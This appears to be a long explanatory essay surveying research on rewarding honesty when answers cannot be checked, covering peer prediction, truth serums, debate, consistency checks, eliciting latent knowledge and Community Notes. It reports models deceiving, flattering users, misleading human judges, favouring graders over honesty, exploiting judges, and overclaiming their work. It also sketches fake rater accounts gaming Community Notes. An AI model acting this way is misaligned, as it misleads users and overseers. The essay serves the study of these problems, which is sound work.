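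This is the original peer prediction method with a logarithmic score, except that a language model supplies the forecasts. The payer no longer has to work them out from the panel's prior, and the answers can be long texts. In the experiments, the expert's prompt described two students, Alice and Bob, and included three earlier questions that both had answered, followed by a new question and Alice's answer. The researchers then supplied Bob's real answer and calculated the probability the expert assigned to its wording. Most of Bob's answer was reasoning, so the reasoning largely determined the score.

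Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward on average.

### Repairing a model trained to deceive

For the training test, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy using peer scores.

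The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The questions came from a set of 37,079 on subjects from mathematics to law. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about one-sixtieth as many as Llama. The researchers used 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to train the damaged model to favor high-scoring ones. All the questions had known answers, but the researchers used these only to measure accuracy.

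The training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on grades from a language-model judge (a model that rates each answer directly), even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

This was a fairly easy test because three of the four participants were honest, so the scores mainly had to identify the fourth. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model that hadn't learned to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that peer scores can restore truthfulness a model has lost, but not that they can make a typical model more truthful.

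### Why a weak expert can be enough

Qiu and colleagues separately tested how well different scores distinguished honest participants from deceptive ones. The participants in each run were copies of one model, some instructed to be honest and others to deceive. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer scores became more reliable as the participants grew relative to the expert, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger.

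The researchers explain this by comparing the expert to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. A juror who can work out the facts alone gains little from the informant's testimony, but one who can't must rely on it. Honest testimony then helps a lot and false testimony does a lot of damage, so the difference between the scores for honest and false testimony is larger.

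Another reason may be that a capable expert could notice from the three example questions that Alice's answers are reliably false, and use her next lie to work out what Bob probably said. The lie would then earn as much as an honest answer, since inverting an answer doesn't change the mutual information. A weak expert is more likely to believe the lie.

The advantage of weak experts was inconsistent. Across 36 pairings of experts and participants, the share of questions on which a model's honest version outscored its deceptive version ranged from 44% to 81%. The share was 79% when a 0.36-billion-parameter expert was paired with participants about 20 times its size, and only 53% when Mistral-7B was paired with copies of itself. But it was 75% when Qwen2.5-7B was paired with participants one-fourteenth its size.

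Detecting lies is also different from detecting mistakes. Qiu and colleagues found that peer scores had a correlation with correctness of 0.19 when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter judge had a correlation of 0.24. These correlations are low partly because correctness has only two values, but someone with a reasonably capable and trustworthy judge may do better to have it grade the answers directly.

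In most of these tests, models were explicitly instructed to deceive. The researchers also used MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback, and found a similar advantage for weak experts.

### When most participants lie

The proof covers a single participant who lies while the others are honest, but not collusion. In tests with four copies of Llama as participants and Mistral-7B as the expert, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants still scored better when two of the four deceived, and results were mixed when three did.

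This is a serious gap for training, because if training teaches a model to lie in a particular way, all its copies will usually learn to lie in the same way. Using models from different companies as participants would help, unless they learn similar habits.

Different prior beliefs cause another problem. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when priors differ, if there are many participants and experts and they come from the same population. The number needed depends on the limits on how much one answer can reveal about another and how far the priors can differ. If these two limits add up to 1 on the logarithmic scale, the formula for a yes-or-no question requires about 630 participants and 630 experts for 95% certainty that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying. The training test had four participants and one expert, so the theorem doesn't explain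 its success.

### Resisting pressure from the user

Models also give insincere answers to please the people they talk to, which is called *sycophancy*. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried to reduce it with the Bayesian truth serum, treating 64 answers from one model as the group of respondents.

The researchers wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a statement in which the user expresses an opinion about the answer. The main model was SmolLM3-3B, which has 3 billion parameters. Each of its 64 answers came with a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". The reward was the sum of the prediction score and the information score, which is higher for answers that are more common than predicted. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely.

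On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user expressed an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the user expressed an opinion, but fell by two percentage points when the user did not.

The predictions matter because pressure makes the user's answer more common. Suppose the 64 samples behave like the school panel, and the user believes that closing the schools saved lives. Half the samples say "yes" to please the user, and the rest answer honestly. In a large group, a sample with a "no" signal can expect these information scores:

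| Answer | Predictions ignore the effect of pressure | Predictions allow for it |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (honest) | −0.42 | 0.28 |
| "Yes" (follows the user) | 0.07 | −0.10 |

If the predictions ignore the pressure to say "yes", that answer will be more common than predicted, and the reward will encourage sycophancy. Once the predictions account for the pressure, the honest answer scores better. The prediction score trains them to do this, so Mytsyk and colleagues expected sycophancy to rise briefly before it fell. They saw this pattern in four of the five runs that used parts of the truth serum, but each setup had only one run, so the rise could be chance.

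Averaged over questions, honesty provably has a higher expected reward than following the user when the group is large and the predictions are suitable. This doesn't prove that training will reduce sycophancy.

### When every answer becomes the same

The researchers retrained the model with different parts of the reward to see which ones mattered. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Reward | Answers that changed under pressure | Accuracy under pressure |
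|---|---|---|
| Information and prediction scores | −19 | +13 |
| Information score alone | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score alone | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |

With only the information score, nothing kept the predictions realistic, and the model collapsed. When asked in the format used for training, it gave the same answer whatever the user said. This removed the measured sycophancy, but accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

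The reward can lead a model toward this state and then leave it there. An answer earns a positive information score while it is becoming more common and the predictions still underestimate its frequency. Once all 64 samples give that answer and predict it with certainty, each earns zero. Because training depends on differences in reward within the group, the reward then no longer changes the model.

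A run with another model, Phi-3, collapsed even though it used both scores. The automatic procedure for choosing the best version picked the collapsed one because its answers never changed under pressure. The researchers replaced it with an earlier version after checking accuracy, which required knowing the correct answers.

The success of the prediction score alone is harder to explain, because that score doesn't depend on the sample's own answer. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that telling the model in its instructions that surprisingly common answers would earn a reward may have discouraged sycophancy. Samples that gave the majority answer may also have made better predictions.

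As with human panels, consistently inverted answers score as well under the truth serum as honest ones. A model trained to follow instructions normally starts out close to honest, and before it could invert its answers consistently, it would have to give a mix of honest and inverted answers, which scores worse. Training is therefore unlikely to lead to inversion, but the reward wouldn't correct a model that was already inverting its answers.

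The results were also weaker with other models. Of the five tested, only SmolLM3 and Phi-3 showed a significant fall in sycophancy on the true-or-false questions. All five stuck to their answers longer on average when the user kept objecting, though the increase was significant for only three. In some of those conversations, the researchers measured only whether the model kept its original answer, so a model could score well just by being stubborn.

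### Labels, computing costs and rare answers

Training on correct answers produced the same improvement with less computing power. Mytsyk and colleagues also trained SmolLM3 on examples in which the correct answer didn't depend on the user's opinion. Only 1% of its answers then changed under pressure, and accuracy under pressure rose by 22 points. The truth serum used about 80 times as much computing power, mainly because it generates 64 answers to every question. One method that adjusted only a small part of the model did slightly better than the truth serum, but its gains disappeared when the instructions changed. With SMART, a more elaborate method that also used correct answers, 17% of answers still changed under pressure.

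The truth serum is therefore most useful to someone with plenty of computing power but few known correct answers. Even then, it may be better to train on the available checkable questions and hope that the habit of resisting pressure carries over to questions that can't be checked.

Mytsyk and colleagues also tried three other peer rewards. Peer truth serum, which gives a larger reward for matching on a rare answer and requires no predictions, reduced the share of changed answers by 15 percentage points. Neither of two versions of Witkowski and Parkes's method for small groups significantly reduced it, and one increased it by 11 percentage points. This is surprising because that method rewards honesty in any group of three or more, while Prelec's version needs a large group.

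The researchers conjecture that rewarding rare answers more reduces sycophancy, because an honest answer can then get a higher reward than the flattering answers around it. The failed methods didn't reward rare answers more, but they also compared each answer with only two others, which made the rewards much noisier. The noise alone might explain the failures. A bonus for rare answers also can't explain why the prediction score worked on its own.

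### Different models checking each other

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different source of evidence, answers from several models. One model proposes answers and three others judge whether they are correct. The method rewards the judges based on how their verdicts relate to one another, and it adjusts the probability of each verdict over ten rounds without retraining the models.

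For each pair of judges, the scoring method counts how often they both say "correct" (a), both say "incorrect" (d), or disagree in each direction (b and c). It then calculates ad − bc, which is zero if either judge always gives the same verdict. The reward is the product of the results from two separate batches of questions. If a judge inverts every verdict, both results change sign, so the reward stays the same.

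The majority verdict achieved 87% accuracy on one set of school science questions, compared with 78% for the best alternative method, and 71% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 60%. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, it achieved only 23%, compared with 18% for the best alternative, and both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Much of the improvement may have come from weaker judges following a stronger one. On the school science questions, the three judges began at 83%, 60% and 57%, and all finished at about 85% or 86%. The proof assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the truth is fixed, but two of the judges were versions of Qwen models, and one of these was the same model that proposed the answers.

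### Scoring written judgments

Some of this research scores texts that have no answer key, such as reviews of scientific papers. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scored a review by how well it helped a language model predict another review of the same paper. Human reviews scored higher on average than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's.

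A review can do well on this measure by repeating the paper's abstract, since other reviewers discuss the same topics. Lu and colleagues therefore rewrote the reviews in a standard style and scored each one only on what it added to a prediction based on the abstract. This lowered the scores of the model-written reviews further. The adjustment works only for shortcuts that whoever sets the reward knows about, so it wouldn't correct for a mistake that every reviewer had learned from the same textbook.

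*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) used a similar peer score to compare how well different models write reviews. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review raised the grades from a GPT-4o judge but not the peer scores.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, simplified the scoring model's task by asking it whether two texts described the same source. After deliberate attempts to distort the scores, this method still ranked faithful texts above problematic ones 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 54% to 67% for judges that rated quality. They mainly interpret the result as measuring how much information a text preserves, and warn that texts could still score well by sharing useless details.

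The most recent study in this line, *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), confirms the trade-off on seven sets of reviews, summaries and answers. Judges agreed best with human ratings but were easier to manipulate than scores based on shared information. In theory, a manipulation that adds no information can raise such a score on average by at most twice the error in estimating the shared information. But that error may be large for kinds of text the scoring model has never seen, and training tends to produce such text if it scores well.

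### From known answers to unknown ones

All the training experiments measured accuracy on questions with known answers, where a model that stops lying usually becomes more accurate. The model that Qiu and colleagues made deceptive had known many of the answers beforehand. On a question such as the effect of school closures, a model may not know the correct answer, so it could stop lying without becoming more accurate.

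The results by subject are also discouraging. The correlation between a model's average peer score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. Qiu and colleagues suspect that peer scores detect deception better in science and mathematics because models' prior beliefs differ less there. Many questions that never resolve, such as moral disputes, are more like the humanities in this respect.

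Sampling one model 64 times also differs from asking 64 epidemiologists. Mytsyk and colleagues treat each sample as an independent signal of what the model believes. If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time, the rate among 64 samples will usually be within about eight percentage points of that. But the samples share the model's mistakes, like panelists who use the same textbook. So although they give independent evidence of the model's belief, together they give little more evidence than one sample would about what the closures did.

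Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical results "say nothing about correctness" and that the reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs. It is also unclear whether the samples meet the theorem's other conditions. The theorem requires the model, in each sample, to treat its own answer as evidence about the answers in the other samples. But the instructions told the model to predict people's answers, and the reward compared that prediction with the other samples' answers.

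Sincerity is easier to test than accuracy on questions that never resolve. Researchers can instruct some copies of a model to argue against their usual view of school closures and see whether they can be identified from their peer scores. They can also check whether a model's estimate changes when the user hopes for a particular result. A model that gives the same answer to everything would pass that second test, however. Low accuracy exposed such models on the true-or-false questions. Without correct answers to compare against, researchers would have to look for suspiciously uniform answers, for example by asking about many policies and checking whether the model says they all saved lives.

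## Can judges, debates or consistency checks replace verification?

A payer can have a judge grade each answer instead of comparing respondents with one another. AI companies often train chatbots this way. People rate a model's answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict those ratings, and training then makes highly rated answers more likely. A language model can also do the grading, which is much cheaper.

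A judge sees the answer but can't check whether it is true, so the reward depends on what convinces the judge. A ministry official, for example, may find a precise estimate of lives saved more convincing than an honest report that the data can't settle the question.

### Training a model to convince its judge

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human ratings. The training barely changed the models' accuracy, but human evaluators, who had three minutes per story question or ten minutes per program, approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 points on the stories and 18 on the programs. The models sometimes convinced them by citing invented evidence.

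In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious flaws in the experiment. The training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward model never saw the stories. They retested only one setup, with the full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

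The flawed version does resemble a question that nobody can check. Neither the model nor its judge had the relevant pages, so the reward could depend only on how good the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing but did not fall. For the school closures, there are no missing pages to give the model or its judge.

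A capable model can also learn to act on what it believes about the judge. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, an automatic grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

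| Version of o3 | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what the grader supposedly wanted. On 14 other coding tests about style, the model also sided with the grader over users or developers more as training went on, though the increase varied by test. These results come from a single training run.

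A model that gives whatever answers the grader rewards behaves just like an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty. If the grader can catch false statements about last month's infections but not about the effect of a closure, the model may answer truthfully about the infections and persuasively about the closure.

### Two models argue before a judge

A judge who can't find the flaw in an answer might recognize it if someone pointed it out. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues based *AI safety via debate* (2018) on this idea. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making statements, and a human judge decides who wins. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. After training, the models can answer without debating.

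The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose one model says that closing the schools saved 10,000 lives. Its opponent replies that the estimate relies on records from one city's hospital, and then that the hospital began counting deaths differently in the week the schools closed. The judge can check that last point by reading one page, without understanding the whole estimate.

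But a dishonest debater can make the flaw hard to find by splitting an easy question into many difficult claims, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The opponent may know that at least one claim is false without being able to say which, and so lose to a bad argument. This happened in earlier experiments with people.

In a proposed form of debate, one debater, Alice, splits her argument into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, only has to give each claim a probability. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way. If neither can find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, Bob wins. Alice therefore gains nothing by hiding an error so well that she can't find it either.

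However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. If Alice's case requires ten independent claims to be true and each has a 99% chance, the whole argument has a 90% chance of holding. If Bob gives each claim 95% instead, this falls to 60%, and Alice may be unable to show that any one of his probabilities is unreasonable. The proof that an honest Alice can win therefore assumes that her argument is *stable*, meaning its conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Bob can protect against false arguments without this assumption.

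The main results also concern questions whose answer, yes or no, has a proof that a human judge can check step by step. The school-closure question may have no such proof. Any estimate of lives saved ultimately relies on a claim such as "infections would have kept growing at the same rate if the schools had stayed open". The judge can decide only whether that claim sounds plausible, so the debate rewards whatever the judge already finds plausible.

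### How prior beliefs affect the verdict

Two experiments tested whether debate helps people whose beliefs may mislead them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims, such as that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, before and after questioning either two debating copies of GPT-4o or a single copy that argued for one side. The single copy was assigned the wrong side about half the time.

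Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The table shows the human judges' accuracy before and after each procedure.

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
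|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptics | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| Unfamiliar science and technology | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

Debate improved accuracy in every row, but its advantage over a single adviser was not statistically significant for the sceptics. Surprisingly, people with mainstream views who started with a correct answer kept it only about 40% of the time when the single adviser argued against it.

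Debate was less reliable when language models were the judges. In Carro and colleagues' tests without assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Presentation can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. Rewriting one side's arguments in a more manipulative style moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one language model, so an arbitrary change of style might have a smaller effect.

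All these questions had known answers, and in the COVID-19 study the debaters could cite sources. Debate helps less when the debaters know no more than the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and others, which found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Debaters may also tell the judge what the judge wants to hear on matters of opinion. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models first answered subjective questions, then chose which side to defend before a judge who was described as holding views that conflicted with their answers. They tended to choose the judge's side.

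### Training with a critic

Debate may be more useful during training than these one-off tests suggest, because a fixed judge's weaknesses matter more the longer a model trains against it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. In one version, the judge read each solution and decided whether it was correct. In the other, the model also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times, the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

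Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without ground truth can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, so the researchers limited its criticisms to 150 words. They knew something was wrong partly because they could measure accuracy. The judge could also solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. A ministry official has no similar way to work out how many people would have died if the schools had been open.

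### Forecasts that contradict each other

Some mistakes can be found without a judge because a model's answers contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that closing the schools saved more than 1,000 lives and a 70% chance that it saved more than 10,000. Any number over 10,000 is also over 1,000, so the second probability should not be higher than the first.

To measure the contradiction, imagine tickets that pay $1 if a claim is true. At these probabilities, the model should be willing to buy a ticket on "more than 10,000" for 70 cents and sell one on "more than 1,000" for 50 cents. It would lose money whatever the truth was:

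| Lives saved | Ticket bought for 70 cents | Ticket sold for 50 cents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | +30 cents | −50 cents | −20 cents |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | −70 cents | −50 cents | −120 cents |
| 1,000 or fewer | −70 cents | +50 cents | −20 cents |

The payer can calculate the guaranteed loss of 20 cents without knowing how many lives were saved, and can use it as a penalty. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses a similar measure, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities in an automated market. For this pair, the profit is about 4 cents per dollar of market subsidy, because prices move as the trader buys. The paper counts a profit of 1 cent or more as a failure.

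A model can avoid the penalty by giving both claims the same probability, whether that is 50%, 99% or 1%. The penalty shows that at least one of the original probabilities was wrong, but not which one, so training might make the more accurate one worse. More checks rule out more combinations of probabilities, but a complete and coherent set of false beliefs passes them all. For example, an epidemiologist who applies the same faulty textbook formula to every city can give perfectly consistent estimates.

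Repeating the same answer is an even weaker sign of knowledge. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all of 30 attempts. Misleading context cut its accuracy on them to 33.8%. Answers held up better when the model also knew related facts, so consistent answers to related questions are more informative than one answer repeated 30 times. But these tests began with correct answers, and false answers supported by related false beliefs might hold up just as well.

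### Finding labels that fit together

Consistency can also be used to draw out what a model already knows. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed *internal coherence maximization*, in which a model labels a large set of statements as true or false without seeing any correct labels. The method looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

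α × (the sum of log P(each label | all the other labels)) − (the number of contradictions).

P is the probability that the model assigns to a label after seeing the others, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the labels follow a pattern the model can predict. Labels that are all "true" would also be easy to predict, so the second part penalizes contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same sum.

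The search starts with about eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps changes that raise the score. It also occasionally keeps one that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck with a poor early guess. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

On school mathematics and a test of common misconceptions, this method worked as well as training on correct labels. It was 80% accurate at guessing from a blog post whether a man or a woman wrote it, a task where models are better than people, compared with 60% for human judges. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored about as well on average as one trained on human labels. But another reward model gave those scores, so this last result depends on a judge.

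The method finds a pattern that is prominent in the model, which need not be truth. The researchers showed this by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule, and the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for both results, proving that such methods work when the model's initial expectations closely approximate the process that produced the data.

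Fabien Roger, who worked on the original method, also took part in a critical study of this approach, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested a version of the method that needs less computation, along with several methods that look for signs of truth in a model's internal activity. When they added a note that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they asked which political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

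This is a serious problem for contested questions. Statements about school closures, for example, could be easy to predict from one another because they come from the same political camp, and labels based on that pattern would be very consistent.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A different approach is to reward accuracy on questions trainers can check, and hope the model is also honest about the rest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why this could fail even if every training answer is correct.

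Researchers imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible action, and people choose the action whose predicted video looks best. A clever enough plan might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, while the video still looks fine. To predict the video correctly, the system must in some sense have represented the theft. The researchers want to train a *reporter*, an added part that uses the system's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

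They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on these cases:

- A *direct translator* finds what the system has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

When people can tell what happened, the truthful model and the human simulator give the same answer, so they get the same reward on every training question. They differ only when the video fools people, which is when the person giving the reward most needs the truth. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies them.

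The same could happen with a model trained on epidemics that experts understand well. If asked about the school closures, a direct translator would report the effect that the model's own analysis implies, while a human simulator would report what epidemiologists would conclude, including the textbook error.

The researchers thought that translation might be the most natural thing for a model to learn, but found no argument that guaranteed it. A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, on the theory that what really happened varies more than what people would conclude. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A human simulator could use the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video, so its answers would vary without reporting what the system knew.

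### Does honesty carry over?

Most of the recent evidence comes from training a model on one set of checkable questions and testing it on another, and the results are mixed. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), a model trained on its own checked solutions to school mathematics problems improved from 45.5% to 51.2% on a harder mathematics test. The forecasting model trained by Chandak and colleagues also stated its confidence more accurately on general knowledge questions.

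But the gains don't always extend even to new questions of the same kind. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) describes models that read both text and images and were trained on feedback from another model. In one set of questions about images, their scores rose an average of 3.5 percentage points on the training questions but fell 1.4 points on new ones. In a set of visual mathematics problems, one of these models improved on both.

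Canavan and colleagues came closer to testing questions without an answer. They mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political statements about how society ought to be run. An ideal method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and the political statements scores in the middle, so nearly all the variation in scores would come from the mathematics. For every method they tested, including one trained on easy comparisons of numbers, the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variation. The political statements received scores about as extreme as those for the mathematics.

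The researchers call this mixture of questions unrealistic, and they used Llama 3.1, which is old by late 2026 standards. The result should still concern anyone who trains a model on checkable questions and then asks it about ethics, because the methods were accurate on mathematics yet gave confident verdicts where there may be nothing to know.

Better models aren't automatically more honest about their own work. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on requests from working scientists, found overclaiming in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 and a GPT-5.6 model had almost the same overall score, but Claude Opus 5 overclaimed in 32.6% of assessments and the GPT-5.6 model in 9.7%.

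A sharper test of transfer would use questions on which experts were confident and wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ, and mathematicians generally accepted it until Percy Heawood found a flaw in 1890. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before 1890 and ask it whether Kempe's proof is valid. A human simulator would say that it is. An honest model that had missed the flaw would give the same answer, so the test would distinguish an honest model from a human simulator only if the model had found the flaw.

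## What do platforms and AI companies reward on contested questions?

People post claims about school closures and ask chatbots about them every day, so social networks and AI companies can't wait for researchers to settle what the closures did. On questions like this, they reward what they can measure, such as agreement between people who usually disagree or equal treatment of two political sides.

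### Notes that both camps find helpful

Community Notes is the fact-checking system of the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The system was originally called Birdwatch, and *Birdwatch* (2022) describes the formula that is still at its core. The formula predicts how rater u will rate note n, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful":

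μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ, the rater term, is how generous this rater is.
- iₙ, the note term, is how helpful people find the note beyond what the other terms explain.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The program searches for the numbers that best reproduce the existing ratings, without any data on people's politics. People who like the same notes therefore end up on the same side. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) calls the two sides "camps" and reports that X measures viewpoint along a single dimension, though X expects to add more. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the program repeats the calculation every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters.

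X shows a note if its note term is at least 0.40. This term leaves out the good ratings a note gets because raters are generous or share its viewpoint.

Suppose a politician posts that closing the schools saved nobody. One note on the post attacks the politician, and another says the post's figures come from the year before the pandemic. Ninety people from camp A (fᵤ = 1) and ten from camp B (fᵤ = −1) rate each note. All the raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and μ is 0.3.

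| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from camp A | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| "Helpful" ratings from camp B | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Share of all ratings that are "helpful" | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint, fₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note term, iₙ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

For the partisan note, the formula has to produce 1 for camp A (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5) and 0 for camp B (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5). The partisan note has more "helpful" ratings, but the formula attributes most of its success to viewpoint. To raise its score from 0.2 to 0.40, the note would need approval from 40% of camp B, and more supporters in camp A wouldn't raise it.

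The calculation is the same whether a note is true or false. A correct note that everyone in camp B rejects gets 0.2, the same as the attack on the politician. If the bridging note were wrong about the figures but sounded right to both camps, it would still get 0.5.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) used this model to look for statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could both accept. Raters said whether they agreed with a statement rather than whether it was helpful. The project's purpose was to find agreement, whereas X has to use agreement as a proxy for accuracy.

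### How well agreement filters errors

Requiring agreement across camps should remove many mistakes, because each camp has a reason to look for errors in notes that favor the other. The notes X publishes do seem accurate. In a 2024 study in *JAMA*, Matthew Allen and colleagues checked about 200 notes on COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97% of them entirely accurate. But vaccine claims are fairly easy to check against published research, so this result may not hold for notes about the effect of a school closure.

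The method also holds back many accurate notes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, examined 283 misleading posts about US elections in 2024 and found that 209 had accurate notes that X wasn't showing to all users. Some of those notes may have had too few ratings, but *Birdwatch* found that most notes in the system's early data were highly polarized.

Even a note that both camps like may not be published right away. The program penalizes large note terms, and *Needs More Ratings* calculates that this is like giving every note about nine imaginary ratings that pull its score toward zero. A note whose score would eventually settle at 0.50 needs about 36 real ratings to reach 0.40, while one that would settle at 0.42 needs about 180. The penalty prevents a few early enthusiasts from getting a note published, but the post can spread while the note collects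 ratings.

The settings in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) penalize viewpoint only a fifth as much as helpfulness, so when either could explain a set of ratings, the program tends to attribute them to viewpoint. According to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews content decisions by X's rival Meta, criticism of the delays led X to test a new way of scoring notes in November 2025.

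### Raters who coordinate, and notes written by AI

Approval from the opposing camp is valuable, which gives organized groups a reason to fake it. Someone could create accounts that rate notes the way camp B does until the program places them in that camp, and then use them all to approve a note that favors camp A. In the example above, seven such accounts would raise the partisan note from 0.2 to just over 0.40 if X did nothing else to stop them.

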